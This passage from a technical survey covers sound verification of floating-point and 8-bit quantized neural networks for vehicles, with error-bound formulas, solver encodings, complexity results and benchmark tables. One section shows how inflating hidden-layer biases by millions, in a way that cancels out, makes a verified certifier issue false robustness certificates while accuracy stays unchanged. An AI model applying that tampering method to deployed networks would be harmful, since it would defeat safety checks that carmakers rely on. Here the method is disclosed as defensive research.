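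In a deep network, each layer passes on the error it receives and adds its own. Let $r_\ell$ limit the size of layer $\ell$'s idealized output, and let $D_\ell$ limit how far the deployed output can be from it. The input is exact, so $D_0 = 0$ and $r_0 = \|x\| + \varepsilon$. For ReLU networks, apart from a tiny term for subnormal numbers,

$$r_\ell = \|W_\ell\|\,r_{\ell-1} + \|b_\ell\|$$

$$D_\ell = \big(\|W_\ell\| + \kappa\,\||W_\ell|\|\big)D_{\ell-1} + \kappa\,\||W_\ell|\|\,r_{\ell-1} + u\|b_\ell\|$$

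Here $\kappa = (1+u)^{n+1} - 1$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer, and $|W_\ell|$ is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The formula uses $|W_\ell|$ because rounding errors grow with the size of the products, even when the products cancel. A similar formula for the difference between two scores at the last layer gives $E_{\text{centre}}$ and $E_{\text{ball}}$.

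All of this assumes that nothing overflows, so the certifier checks each layer in turn. From $r_{\ell-1} + D_{\ell-1}$, it calculates the largest possible single product and the largest possible sum of absolute products. The single product must stay below the format's maximum (65,504 in float16 and about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ in float32), and so must the sum plus the rounding allowance and the largest bias. Each layer's check uses only the previous layer's error bound, so the argument isn't circular.

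The theory has machine-checked proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. Besides Rocq's usual axioms, the proofs assume ten standard facts about spectral norms. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python and has no machine-checked proof. Murray checked that its real-arithmetic part exactly reproduces the outputs of Tobler and colleagues' verified program, and audited the rest by hand. Murray used AI tools to develop both the proofs and the Python. This matters less for the proofs because Rocq checks every step, but a mistake in the Python could still produce a false certificate.

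### False certificates from the verified program

Before building the new certifier, Murray tested whether the old one needed replacing. A Lipschitz check underestimates robustness, and this margin might have been enough to offset the rounding error. The test used Tobler and colleagues' networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

The first search allowed any float32 input. It started from a test image, used a standard attack to find a nearby image with a different label, and narrowed in on the point where the label changed. It found 30 false certificates for each of the three networks, then stopped. Their radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In float16 they were between 0.0004 and 0.009, so the problem is worse in coarser formats.

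The second search used unaltered test images, allowed only 8-bit pixel values, and kept the usual radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. It found no counterexamples. This supports the earlier estimate that false certificates are rare for normally trained float32 networks, but it doesn't prove the certificates true, because the search can miss counterexamples.

Murray then used the same effect as in the sum with 1,000,000, adding between one and four million, depending on the network, to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer. A bias added to the output layer cancels this change. In exact arithmetic the scores barely change, and $L$ doesn't change at all. On the chip, the large values leave rounding errors when they cancel, and the deviation grows by about six orders of magnitude.

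| Network | Added bias | Certified test images that the search refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, so an accuracy test would not reveal the change. Most of the counterexamples in the previous section needed pixel changes far smaller than a camera can record, but those for the altered networks do not, so they are the most relevant so far for a carmaker that receives weights from a supplier. The new certifier rejected every refuted case from both searches, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii.

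### The cost in certified accuracy

Murray measured the percentage of test inputs that a network classified correctly and the certifier certified. Besides the three image sets, the tests used EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits, in two versions) and HIGGS (measurements from particle physics). All the networks ran in float32.

| Network | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, float32 | Murray, float32 with measurements | ERAN, real arithmetic | ERAN, float32, generous | ERAN, float32, as shipped |
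|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 | – | – | – |

Covering float32 rounding lowers the results only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where it halves the result. The inputs explain the larger loss, not the network's size, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one point. Rounding errors grow with the Euclidean norm of the input, which is about 207 times the radius for a CIFAR-10 image and 35 times for an EMNIST image. A one-megapixel colour image from a camera has about 1,000 times as many values as a CIFAR-10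 image, so its norm is about 30 times larger. At the same radius, the rounding allowance would probably use up every margin.

The "with measurements" column uses an extra run in float64. At the test input, the engineer measures how far the float32 activations are from the float64 ones, then adds the float64 run's own small error bound. Knowing the activations' actual sizes from the float64 run also tightens the bound for the rest of the region. On CIFAR-10, these measurements recover more than half of the loss. In a vehicle project, the float32 activations would have to come from the target chip or an exact replica of it, and accelerator vendors don't always expose them.

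As shipped, ERAN's float32 analysis certifies almost nothing on four of the five image networks, largely because rounding errors build up in its own float32 calculations. Murray therefore also ran a modified version that calculates in float64 but widens products by the float32 rounding error. This version isn't sound because it doesn't fully account for float32 additions, so its results are better than a sound analysis of the same kind would give. Even so, it falls well behind Murray's certifier on every network except MNIST. It took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a data-center GPU, while Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a setup of up to a few minutes per network.

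The comparison favors Murray's method in one respect, though, because all six networks were trained with a method that keeps Lipschitz constants small. On an ordinary network, the global constant is often so large that the check fails even in real arithmetic, and ERAN might then do better. ERAN also had an advantage, because it verified a smaller region that lies inside the one Murray's method verified.

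Neither tool certified anything in float16 or lost any certifications in float64. Murray's float16 analysis assumed float16 additions, whereas the modified ERAN allowed for float16 rounding only in the products. Murray names float32 accumulation as future work, and the calculation above suggests that it would make a large difference to Murray's certifier.

### Solvers, and tools for every order

MILP verifiers are complete for the idealized model. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) extend them to floating-point networks in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*. Their tool, FMIPVerify, first replaces the floating-point network with one that calculates in real intervals wide enough to contain the rounding. In outline, the equation $z = Wx + b$ becomes a pair of inequalities that let $z$ differ from $Wx + b$ by a small allowance. FMIPVerify then encodes this interval network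 as a MILP problem without further approximation.

A proof from this method can cover every output of the deployed model, but a counterexample may exist only in the wider network. According to Murray, the experiments used 7-by-7-pixel images and networks about a tenth the size of those in the table. Even a careful model of the network doesn't prevent rounding errors inside the solver. Such errors in commercial MILP solvers contributed to MIPVerify's false claims.

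Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, replace the MILP solver with one that rounds every interval outward on a GPU. Their solver, JET, repeatedly narrows the range of each neuron, both forwards from the inputs and backwards from the violated property, and splits the problem when it can't narrow the ranges further. Rounding outward protects against rounding errors in the verifier, but JET's equations describe the idealized model, so its proofs don't cover rounding on the chip. PyRAT's team says that it maintains floating-point soundness, but Tsao and Talbot point out that this guarantee holds only for the CPU version, because the GPU version runs on PyTorch, which can't control the direction of rounding.

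In a presentation from a project with the automotive supplier Continental, Szász announces two verifiers designed to handle any order of additions. FPSoundIBP uses intervals (IBP stands for interval bound propagation), and FPSoundSymbolic, judging by its name, probably uses linear expressions like CROWN's. Szász says that only these tools can bound the errors in the networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic. The slides don't describe the algorithm or report any measurements, and no paper on either tool seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Murray's bound is also valid for every order, so the new tools would improve on it only if they gave tighter intervals or worked on a wider range of networks. A safety argument can't rely on either tool until a proof is published.

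Another approach is to give C source code to a program verifier, but Manino and colleagues found that these tools solve few cases even for small networks.

### What each method assumes about the chip

| Question | Intervals in the chip's order | ERAN's GPUPoly | Murray's certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of additions | The engineer must know it | Any, according to its developers | Any, but the Rocq proof covers only one fixed order |
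| Fused multiply-add | Covered if the verifier rounds outward after both steps | Covered in the analysis's own order | Covered by the bound above, but not by the Rocq proof |
| Flush-to-zero | Needs wider intervals near zero | Not covered by the widened products | Covered by an extension without a Rocq proof |
| Mixed precision | Possible, operation by operation | One format throughout | One format throughout |

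Fused multiply-add only removes roundings, so no product gains more than $n$ factors and the bound for a dot product still holds.

With flush-to-zero, the chip replaces subnormal results with 0 to save time. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in float32 and offers no supported way to turn it off. In float32 each flush changes a result by less than $2^{-126}$, so the error allowance barely grows. In float16 the limit is $2^{-14}$, and the allowance for a dot product of 512 terms reaches about 0.08, which could change the verification result when the margin is small.

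Other features of real kernels need attention as well:

- "Any order" does not mean any algorithm. Winograd convolution transforms the inputs and weights before multiplying, so the dot-product bound doesn't apply to it.
- Some kernels start the accumulator at the bias instead of adding the bias at the end. The bias then goes through up to $n$ roundings, but Murray's formula allows for one. Treating the bias as an extra weight with a constant input of 1 corrects this.
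- Some GPUs can run float32 layers in a mode called TF32, which keeps only 11 significant bits of each input. The engineer should switch it off or include that rounding in the bound.
- Murray's theory covers only activation functions that don't round, such as ReLU. It excludes sigmoid, tanh and anything else that needs an exponential.

The last restriction also rules out softmax, often the only floating-point operation left in an 8-bit classifier. If the vehicle needs only the label, the program can pick the highest score before the softmax, and the proof doesn't have to cover softmax at all. Softmax keeps the order of the scores in exact arithmetic, but in floating point it can turn two close scores into a tie.

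## Verifying the integer model directly

When a network runs in 8-bit integers, an engineer can encode the integer function itself and use a solver to search for an input that violates the property. Rounding needs no error allowance because it is part of the encoded function. If the encoding matches the chip's arithmetic, any counterexample should also violate the property on the chip. The main obstacle is size, since the published complete tools of this kind have mostly verified small classifiers of 28-by-28-pixel images.

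### One layer as constraints

For one output channel of a quantized layer, let $x_j$ be the stored inputs, $w_j$ the stored weights after subtracting their zero point, and $b$ the stored bias. The chip computes the accumulator $A$, the rescaled value $v$ and the output $y$:

$$A = \sum_j w_j(x_j - Z_x) + b, \qquad v = \mathrm{Round}(MA), \qquad y = \mathrm{clamp}(Z_y + v,\ L,\ U)$$

Here $M$ is the channel's scale ratio, $Z_x$ and $Z_y$ are the input and output zero points, and $L$ and $U$ are the clamping limits. With a fused ReLU, $L$ equals $Z_y$.

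A bit-vector SMT encoding reproduces these steps on words of fixed width. If the kernel stores $M$ as an integer $M_0$ and a total right shift of $s$ bits, the formula is

$$P = M_0 A, \qquad v = (P + 2^{s-1}) \gg s, \qquad y = \mathrm{ite}(Z_y + v < L,\ L,\ \mathrm{ite}(Z_y + v > U,\ U,\ Z_y + v))$$

The product $P$ needs 64 bits. The operator $\gg$ is a right shift that keeps the sign, and $\mathrm{ite}(c, a, b)$ means $a$ if $c$ is true and $b$ otherwise. Adding $2^{s-1}$ before the shift rounds to the nearest integer, with ties rounded up. Also subtracting 1 when $P$ is negative rounds ties away from zero instead. The solver typically translates every operation into logic gates and searches for bit values that satisfy them all.

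An integer linear programming (ILP) solver accepts only linear constraints on integer variables, so rounding becomes two inequalities:

$$v - MA \leq 0.5, \qquad MA - v \leq 0.5 - \varepsilon$$

Exactly one integer $v$ satisfies both. The small constant $\varepsilon$ is needed because these solvers don't support strict inequalities. Clamping is a maximum followed by a minimum, and each needs a yes-or-no choice like the one for a ReLU in the opening section.

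### The two-weight example in a solver

In the opening example, the stored weights are 3 and −3 and each stored input is 25 or 26. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers, the question whether the rival class can win looks like this:

```
(declare-const x1 (_ BitVec 8))
(declare-const x2 (_ BitVec 8))
(define-fun A () (_ BitVec 32)
  (bvsub (bvmul (_ bv3 32) ((_ sign_extend 24) x1))
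         (bvmul (_ bv3 32) ((_ sign_extend 24) x2))))
(assert (and (bvsge x1 (_ bv25 8)) (bvsle x1 (_ bv26 8))))
(assert (and (bvsge x2 (_ bv25 8)) (bvsle x2 (_ bv26 8))))
(assert (bvslt A (_ bv0 32)))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The solver returns "sat" with $x_1 = 25$, $x_2 = 26$, the only input that makes the accumulator negative. An ILP solver that minimizes $3x_1 - 3x_2$ over the same ranges finds the same point, where the expression equals −3.

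Requantization changes the answer. With $M = 0.1$, the product $MA$ is always a multiple of 0.1, so the encoding is exact for any $\varepsilon$ up to 0.1. For $A = -3$, the two inequalities put $v$ between $-0.8 + \varepsilon$ and 0.2, so the only possible integer is 0. No input now gives $v < 0$, so the solver reports that the rival never wins. But all four inputs end in a tie, as in the opening section, so an engineer who forgets to check for ties would accept as verified a network that can't tell the two classes apart.

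### Why finitely many inputs are still hard

The example has only four possible inputs, but a 28-by-28 image has $3^{784}$, or about $10^{374}$, if every pixel can stay the same or move one step up or down. An 8-bit activation is also harder to analyze than a ReLU because it has up to 256 flat steps instead of two straight pieces, so methods that rely on linear programming lose most of their advantage.

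Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that verifying the integer model is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Verifying the idealized model is NP-complete, which most researchers believe is easier. For NP problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in this case by running the network on a claimed counterexample.

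The PSPACE result depends on how the problem is stated. The specification is a bit-vector formula, which can apply operations such as AND and OR to whole words, and the input gives the word width in binary. The input therefore needs only 21 binary digits to specify a word width of 1,048,576 bits. The proof uses such long words to store entire truth tables.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, worked out how the difficulty varies with these assumptions:

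| What the verifier receives | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Network in exact rational arithmetic | NP-complete | Not considered |
| Network with weights already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational weights and a fixed-point format to apply | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational weights and a floating-point format with a fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
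| Rational weights and any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, and within NEXPTIME |

NEXPTIME is an even larger class, in which just checking a solution may take exponential time. Alsmann and colleagues say the problem jumps to PSPACE because of the richer specification language, not because of quantization. But their table shows that the language alone doesn't cause the jump, since the problem stays NP-complete when the weights are already quantized.

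Verifying that a car's 8-bit network gives the correct class the highest score falls in the second row, under linear specifications, so it is in the same complexity class as verifying the idealized model. Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantized networks are feasible without asymptotic overhead, but this concerns worst-case growth, and solver performance on the two problems has differed greatly in practice.

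### From bit-vectors to integer programming, 2019 to 2023

The main complete methods all predate 2025. The tests below use MNIST digits unless stated otherwise, and the radius is the number of steps by which each 8-bit pixel may change.

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, introduced the bit-vector encoding for networks of more than one bit and gave it to Boolector, a general-purpose SMT solver. When they added the terms of each sum one after another, Boolector timed out on every problem. It could solve the problems when they repeatedly split each sum into halves, so that the additions formed a balanced tree, although both versions give the same integer.

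The main network had 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. The median check took 18 minutes at 6 bits, 3 hours 41 minutes at 8 bits and almost 9 hours at 10 bits. Reluplex, a verifier for the idealized model, solved most of the same cases almost instantly.

Reluplex's verdicts were sometimes wrong for the quantized versions, however. Of the 244 test images, 2.9% at 8 bits and 25% at 6 bits had a counterexample in the quantized network even though Reluplex had verified the idealized model as robust. Much of the 6-bit figure is probably ordinary loss of accuracy, because that network misclassified about 27% of the images even when they were unperturbed. Less often, the idealized model had a counterexample and the quantized network had none (0.4% of images at 8 bits).

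Using more bits does not always make a network's classification of a given image more robust. Giacobbe and colleagues found an altered image of a zero that the 7-bit and 9-bit networks classified as a five, while the 8-bit and floating-point networks still classified it correctly. Overall, the share of images that were robust rose with precision, from 70% at 6 bits to 91% at 9. But a proof for one bit width can't be carried over to another, even a more precise one. This was also true of a small controller that balances a pole on a cart. Converting it from 8 bits to 9 or 10 slightly changed its output, although all three versions got a perfect score in simulation.

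Henzinger and colleagues kept the encoding and made it smaller in three ways. They first used interval analysis to find the range of each neuron, then:

- removed the branches of the clamp that the range rules out
- gave each variable only as many bits as its range needs
- reused multiplications, for example by computing $6x$ as $3x$ shifted left by one bit

The median time for a solved MNIST case fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. At radius 4, the tool solved 54 of 97 cases, compared with one before. Almost all of the gain came from the first change. Without it, the tool solved 88 cases across all radii instead of 318. Removing either of the other changes reduced the total by at most three.

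These figures may come from a smaller network than the 784-64-32-10 one that Henzinger and colleagues describe. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reused the network in *QVIP* but list it as 784-64-10. When they reran the SMT tool on it, they got almost the same success rates as the original paper. On a 784-64-32-10 network that they trained themselves, the same tool solved only 42% of cases at radius 1 and none at radius 3.

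*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021), the work behind the QNNVerifier tool, analyzes the network's source code instead of a separate mathematical description. An "assume" statement limits the inputs, an "assert" statement gives the property, and a software model checker searches for a run that breaks it. The method supports fixed-point and floating-point code and replaces activations such as the sigmoid with lookup tables. It covered 52 test cases and verified networks with hundreds of neurons in under an hour. This approach suits a carmaker that has the source code of its kernels, because there is less to translate by hand, but it doesn't help with a vendor's closed accelerator library.

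QVIP replaced the SMT solver with the ILP solver Gurobi. QVIP gives each possible output of a neuron a 0-or-1 variable, requires exactly one of these variables to be 1, and links each to the range of sums that round to that output. A 6-bit neuron needs up to 64 variables, but interval analysis removes most of them. In the paper's worked example, it cut one neuron's variables from 64 to 9. On the 53 cases that the SMT tool could solve at radius 4, QVIP took 11 seconds in total and the SMT tool took 4,800.

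*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the two rounding inequalities shown earlier, which need far fewer variables. Its tool, EQV, uses gradients to search for a counterexample and bound propagation to try to prove the property. It passes unresolved cases to Gurobi with the bounds already filled in.

Rounding makes the gradient of an integer network zero almost everywhere, so gradient search usually has no direction to follow. EQV therefore computes gradients on a copy of the network that produces the rounded values but treats each rounding step as having a slope of 1. These gradients may lead the search in a poor direction, but running the integer network on the result shows whether a counterexample is real.

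The two additions help in different cases. On a 784-512-512-10 network at radius 4, bound propagation cut five-minute timeouts from 97 in 100 to 16. On a 784-100-10 network at radius 16, where many images have counterexamples, gradient search cut the timeouts from 60 to 15. Giving the solver 20 threads improved efficiency by less than 10%.

| Tool | Network | Bits | Radius | Time limit per image | Solved |
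|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | 784-64-32-10 | 6 to 10 | 1 or 2 | 24 hours | 244 of 300 at every bit width |
| QVIP | 784-64-10 | 6 | 4 | 2 hours | 97 of 97 |
| QVIP | 784-64-32-10 | 6 | 4 | 2 hours | 12 of 49 |
| EQV | 784-100-10 | 8 | 4 | 5 minutes | 100 of 100 |
| EQV | 784-512-512-10 | 8 | 4 | 30 minutes | 89 of 100 |
| EQV | 784-512-512-10 | 8 | 8 | 30 minutes | 18 of 100 |

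The rows are only roughly comparable because the networks differ in training as well as size. Huang and colleagues say their comparison with QVIP is for reference only.

### The frontier at the end of 2026

No complete tool seems to have gone far beyond EQV since. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, published in November, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) still name QVIP, EQV and the SMT tools as the recent exact methods and say these methods struggle to scale.

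EQV's largest network has about 670,000 weights, while the ResNet-50 in Shin's processor tests has about 25 million. The radii are also small. A radius of four pixel steps is about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.1 in the MIPVerify experiments on idealized MNIST networks. At a radius of 16 steps, or about 0.06, EQV proved none of the images robust for its largest network. These tools therefore cannot produce a complete proof for an integer camera network. Small networks with few inputs, such as a battery-charge estimator or a controller, are much better candidates.

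Recent progress has come from incomplete methods. Debbas and colleagues use zonotopes, which describe each neuron as a center plus multiples of shared noise terms, and so keep track of values that depend on the same input. They enclose rounding and clamping together in a single sloping strip,

$$\lambda x + \mu - e \ \leq\ \mathrm{clamp}(\mathrm{Round}(x), 0, C) \ \leq\ \lambda x + \mu + e$$

where $C$ is the upper clamping limit. If $x$ stays between the clamping limits but can round to more than one integer, the strip is simply $x \pm 0.5$. Handling the two operations separately would add two noise terms per neuron instead of one and give looser bounds. Debbas and colleagues prove that their strip is as narrow as possible. They developed it to bound quantization error, but the zonotope for the integer network also contains all its possible outputs. It could therefore prove a property by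 itself or narrow the ranges for a complete solver.

### Where published encodings differ from the chip

Most of these tools verify a simpler integer model than the one in a car:

| Source | Scale ratio | Zero points | Rounding | Where the bias enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | Power of two | All 0 | Down | After the shift |
| Henzinger and colleagues | Power of two | All 0 | Down, in the formula | Before the shift |
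| QVIP | Power of two | All 0 | Nearest, ties upward | After scaling, before rounding |
| EQV | Any, with separate weight scales per output neuron | Any | Nearest, ties upward | After scaling, before rounding |
| Debbas and colleagues | Power of two | All 0 | Nearest, ties to even | After scaling, before rounding |
| Typical deployed engine | Any, per output channel | Often nonzero for activations | Depends on the kernel | In the 32-bit accumulator |

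EQV comes closest to matching the deployed arithmetic, and Huang and colleagues describe it as the first tool to capture PyTorch's quantization scheme precisely. An engineer would still have to check that it rounds ties and represents biases the same way as the kernel on the chip. For example, with a scale ratio of 0.01, a bias of 50 accumulator units equals half an output step, so rounding it to a whole number of output steps would either remove it or double it.

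The rounding rule alone can change the verification result, as an example from Sena and colleagues shows. Their small network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 4x_2)$, and its output must be at least 2.7. For the input (0.749, 0.498), the idealized output is 2.745, which is safe. With 6 fractional bits and rounding down, the inputs become 47/64 and 31/64, and the output falls to about 2.69, which is unsafe. Rounding to the nearest value gives 48/64 and 32/64, and the output is 2.75, which is safe.

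Tie rules matter most when the scale ratio is a power of two. If $M = 1/128$, one in every 128 accumulator values falls exactly halfway between two integers. If the stored 32-bit multiplier is odd and the engine rounds only once, almost no accumulator values fall halfway. An engine that rounds twice can still produce ties in its second step, as in the earlier example with $M = 0.01$.

One way to avoid modeling these details is to encode requantization as a list of thresholds. The output never decreases as the accumulator grows, whichever of these rounding rules the kernel uses. For each possible output $t$, the engineer can therefore calculate the smallest accumulator value $T_t$ that gives at least $t$. With $M = 0.01$, an output of 3 starts at 250 for the fixed-point kernels described earlier, but at 251 for the floating-point kernel that rounds ties to even. QVIP's encoding already has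 a yes-or-no variable $q_t$ for each output value, so it only needs different thresholds:

$$\sum_t q_t = 1, \qquad \sum_t T_t\, q_t \ \leq\ A \ \leq\ \sum_t (T_{t+1} - 1)\, q_t, \qquad y = \sum_t t\, q_t$$

The lowest output has no lower threshold and the highest has no upper threshold, so the bounds on $A$ from interval analysis take their place. This method handles per-channel scales, double rounding and any tie rule without an $\varepsilon$, but it uses up to 256 variables per neuron before interval analysis, while EQV uses only a few.

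The constant $\varepsilon$ is a weakness in the two-inequality version. With a total shift of 37 bits, $MA$ can come within $2^{-37}$ of a tie, far less than Gurobi's default tolerance of about 0.000001, so the solver might accept either of two rounded values. Large coefficients are a problem in both versions. Gurobi also accepts a binary variable that is off by 0.00001, which a coefficient of 1,000,000 turns into an error of 10 accumulator units. An engineer can tighten the tolerances and narrow the ranges, but a proof from a floating-point ILP solver is not exact evidence, even for an integer network. A bit-vector solver doesn't have this problem and could confirm the result if the network is small enough.

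Other parts of the engine may also need changes to the encoding:

- Nonzero input zero points add only a constant to each sum, but padding at the image border must use the zero point, not 0.
- A layer fused with batch normalization needs the merged weights from the finished engine, and a fused ReLU must not have a rounding step of its own.
- A residual connection, which adds the outputs of two layers, must first bring them to a common scale, and this involves extra rounding. Average pooling also rounds.
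- If the processor uses the saturating 16-bit sums that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra describe, the encoding must include that limit unless the weights rule out saturation.
- The property must use the chip's rule for equal scores. QVIP lets the class with the lower index win, while Giacobbe and colleagues assume that scores are never equal.

Engineers can also rewrite an encoding for speed without changing its meaning. According to *Neural Model Checking* (2024), negative numbers greatly slowed the SMT solver Bitwuzla. Summing the positive and negative weights separately and subtracting once at the end made the solver faster.

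### Checking the encoding against the chip

An encoding is a program, so it needs testing too. A good first step is to fix the input to a real image and have the solver compute the output. The solver should find exactly one output, and it should match the chip's output in every byte. If it finds a second output, the constraints are too loose, and if it finds no output at all, they contradict each other. A contradiction is dangerous because it rules out every counterexample, so the solver would report every property as proved.

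The solver can also generate difficult test inputs, such as an image that puts a chosen accumulator value exactly on a threshold, one below it, or just beyond a clamping limit. An engineer can then run that image on the chip. If the chip doesn't expose its accumulators, a small test layer can show where its output changes from one step to the next. The test layer should have the same shape as the real one, since the compiler may choose another kernel for a different shape. It also needs at least one nonzero weight, or the graph optimizer may compute its output in advance.

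Every counterexample deserves a run on the chip as well. One that fails there is a real defect in the network. One that the chip classifies correctly points to an error in the encoding, and the pattern of mismatches often suggests where:

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A few outputs differ by one step | Tie rule, or rounding once instead of twice |
| About half the outputs are one step too low | The encoding rounds down and the chip rounds to nearest |
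| Only some channels differ | One scale for the whole layer instead of per-channel scales |
| Only values near the image border differ | Padding with 0 instead of the zero point |
| Only large sums differ | Saturation or a narrower accumulator |
| All outputs of a channel differ by the same amount | Bias or zero point |
| The solver "proves" a property that a test input violates | Contradictory constraints, or solver tolerance |

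Engineers should repeat these checks for each type of processor. Shin found disagreements between integer kernels, so an encoding that matches one chip exactly may be wrong for another.

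## Verifying the idealized model and adding an error bound

An engineer can avoid encoding the chip's integer arithmetic in a solver by splitting the proof in two. An ordinary verifier proves that the idealized model satisfies the property with some margin, and a second tool proves that the deployed outputs always differ from the idealized ones by less than that margin. The first proof can use the field's fastest verifiers. The second is harder because the error bounds that current tools compute for 8-bit networks are often wide.

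### The transfer argument

Let $f_i(x)$ be the idealized score of class $i$, and let $g_i(x)$ be the deployed score, converted from its stored integer to a real number. Let $c$ be the correct class. Suppose that for every input $x$ in the region $D$ and every rival class $k$,

$$f_c(x) - f_k(x) \geq d, \qquad |g_c(x) - f_c(x)| < \tfrac{d}{2}, \qquad |g_k(x) - f_k(x)| < \tfrac{d}{2}$$

Then $g_c(x)$ is greater than $f_c(x) - d/2$, and $g_k(x)$ is less than $f_k(x) + d/2$. Subtracting gives

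$$g_c(x) - g_k(x) \ >\ f_c(x) - f_k(x) - d \ \geq\ 0$$

so the deployed model also chooses $c$, without a tie. If the property instead keeps a single output inside a safe limit, such as a steering command, the error may use up the whole distance $d$ to the limit. Murray's floating-point check relies on the same reasoning.

The argument is short, but it has four premises that are easy to miss:

- Both proofs must use the same region and interpret the inputs in the same way. If one tool reads the stored pixel 9 as 9/15 and the other as 9/16, their results don't fit together.
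- The idealized region must contain the real value of every input that the chip can receive. With an input step of 0.02, a sensor value of 0.503 becomes the integer 25, which stands for 0.50. A proof for the region from 0.503 to 0.517 doesn't cover it. The engineer can widen the region or count input rounding as part of the error.
- The error bound must include every rounding step: weights, biases, requantization, clamping, residual additions, average pooling and the final scores.
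- The bound must hold for both scores. If the idealized scores are 2.0 and 1.5, and the correct class loses only 0.1, the decision still changes when the rival gains 0.6.

In the opening section's two-weight example, the argument rightly fails, because the error of up to 0.0158 exceeds the margin of 0.0088. (The margin already combines two scores, so its error has to stay below $d$, not $d/2$.)

The test can fail even when the property is true, because it compares the worst error with the smallest margin even if they occur at different inputs. The error of 0.0158 occurs at the stored input (26, 25), where the idealized margin is 0.0218 and the correct class still wins.

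The sign of the error also matters. With a weight step of 0.05, the stored weights are 7 and −6, representing 0.35 and −0.30. The deployed margin is larger than the idealized one at every input, by 0.0100 to 0.0104. An absolute error bound of 0.0104 exceeds the smallest idealized margin, 0.0088, so the argument fails even though the smallest deployed margin is 0.019. Only a drop in the margin can change the decision, so engineers should keep both ends of the error interval instead of its largest absolute value.

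### Propagating the difference between two networks

The simplest way to bound the error is to bound each network's output separately and subtract. If a score lies between 0 and 10 in both networks, this only bounds the error between −10 and 10, even if the two scores never differ by more than 0.1.

QEBVerif, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, computes the difference layer by layer instead. Let $x$ be a layer's idealized inputs and $x + \delta$ the deployed ones. Let $W$ be the original weights and $\widetilde W$ the real values of the stored weights. The difference between the two weighted sums is

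$$\widetilde W(x + \delta) - Wx = \widetilde W\delta + (\widetilde W - W)x$$

The term $\widetilde W\delta$ is the error propagated from earlier layers, and $(\widetilde W - W)x$ is the new error from rounding this layer's weights. QEBVerif adds the bias difference and half an activation step in each direction for requantization.

The activation function can then shrink or enlarge the difference. The difference stays the same if both neurons are certain to be positive and below the upper clamping limit, and becomes zero if both are certain to be negative. An idealized ReLU can be always active, always inactive or uncertain, and a clamped neuron has six possible patterns, so the tool has to handle 18 combinations.

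Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a 4-bit network that has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. If ties round up, the largest error for the nine stored inputs within one step of (9, 6) is 0.067. It occurs at (9, 6), where the idealized output is 0.192 and the quantized output is 0.125. A kernel that rounds ties to even would produce an error of 0.071 at (9, 5), because one hidden value there is exactly 2.5 before rounding. QEBVerif's half-step allowance covers both rounding rules.

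Running all 49 inputs within three steps of (9, 6) through both networks gives true errors from −0.152 to 0.002. QEBVerif's interval analysis gives −0.245 to 0.118. This interval is sound but more than twice as wide as necessary, largely because the analysis allows both hidden neurons to round in the worst direction at once.

QEBVerif also has a symbolic mode, which keeps each bound as a linear expression in the network's inputs, as CROWN does, and computes numbers only at the end. The table gives average widths of the error interval for 8-bit MNIST networks, with each pixel allowed to change by three steps. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that the error stays below each of five thresholds (1, 2, 4, 6 and 8) for 30 images, for a total of 150 tasks per network.

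| Hidden layers | Separate bounds, subtracted | Interval mode | Symbolic mode | Tasks proved in symbolic mode | Seconds per task, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 7.95 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 136 | 1.4 |
| 2 × 100 | 24.58 | 5.99 | 2.14 | 108 | 2.8 |
| 3 × 100 | 55.42 | 40.84 | 3.48 | 86 | 4.6 |
| 2 × 512 | 32.43 | 8.99 | 2.39 | 128 | 21 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 226.1 | 226.1 | 6.20 | 27 | 274 |

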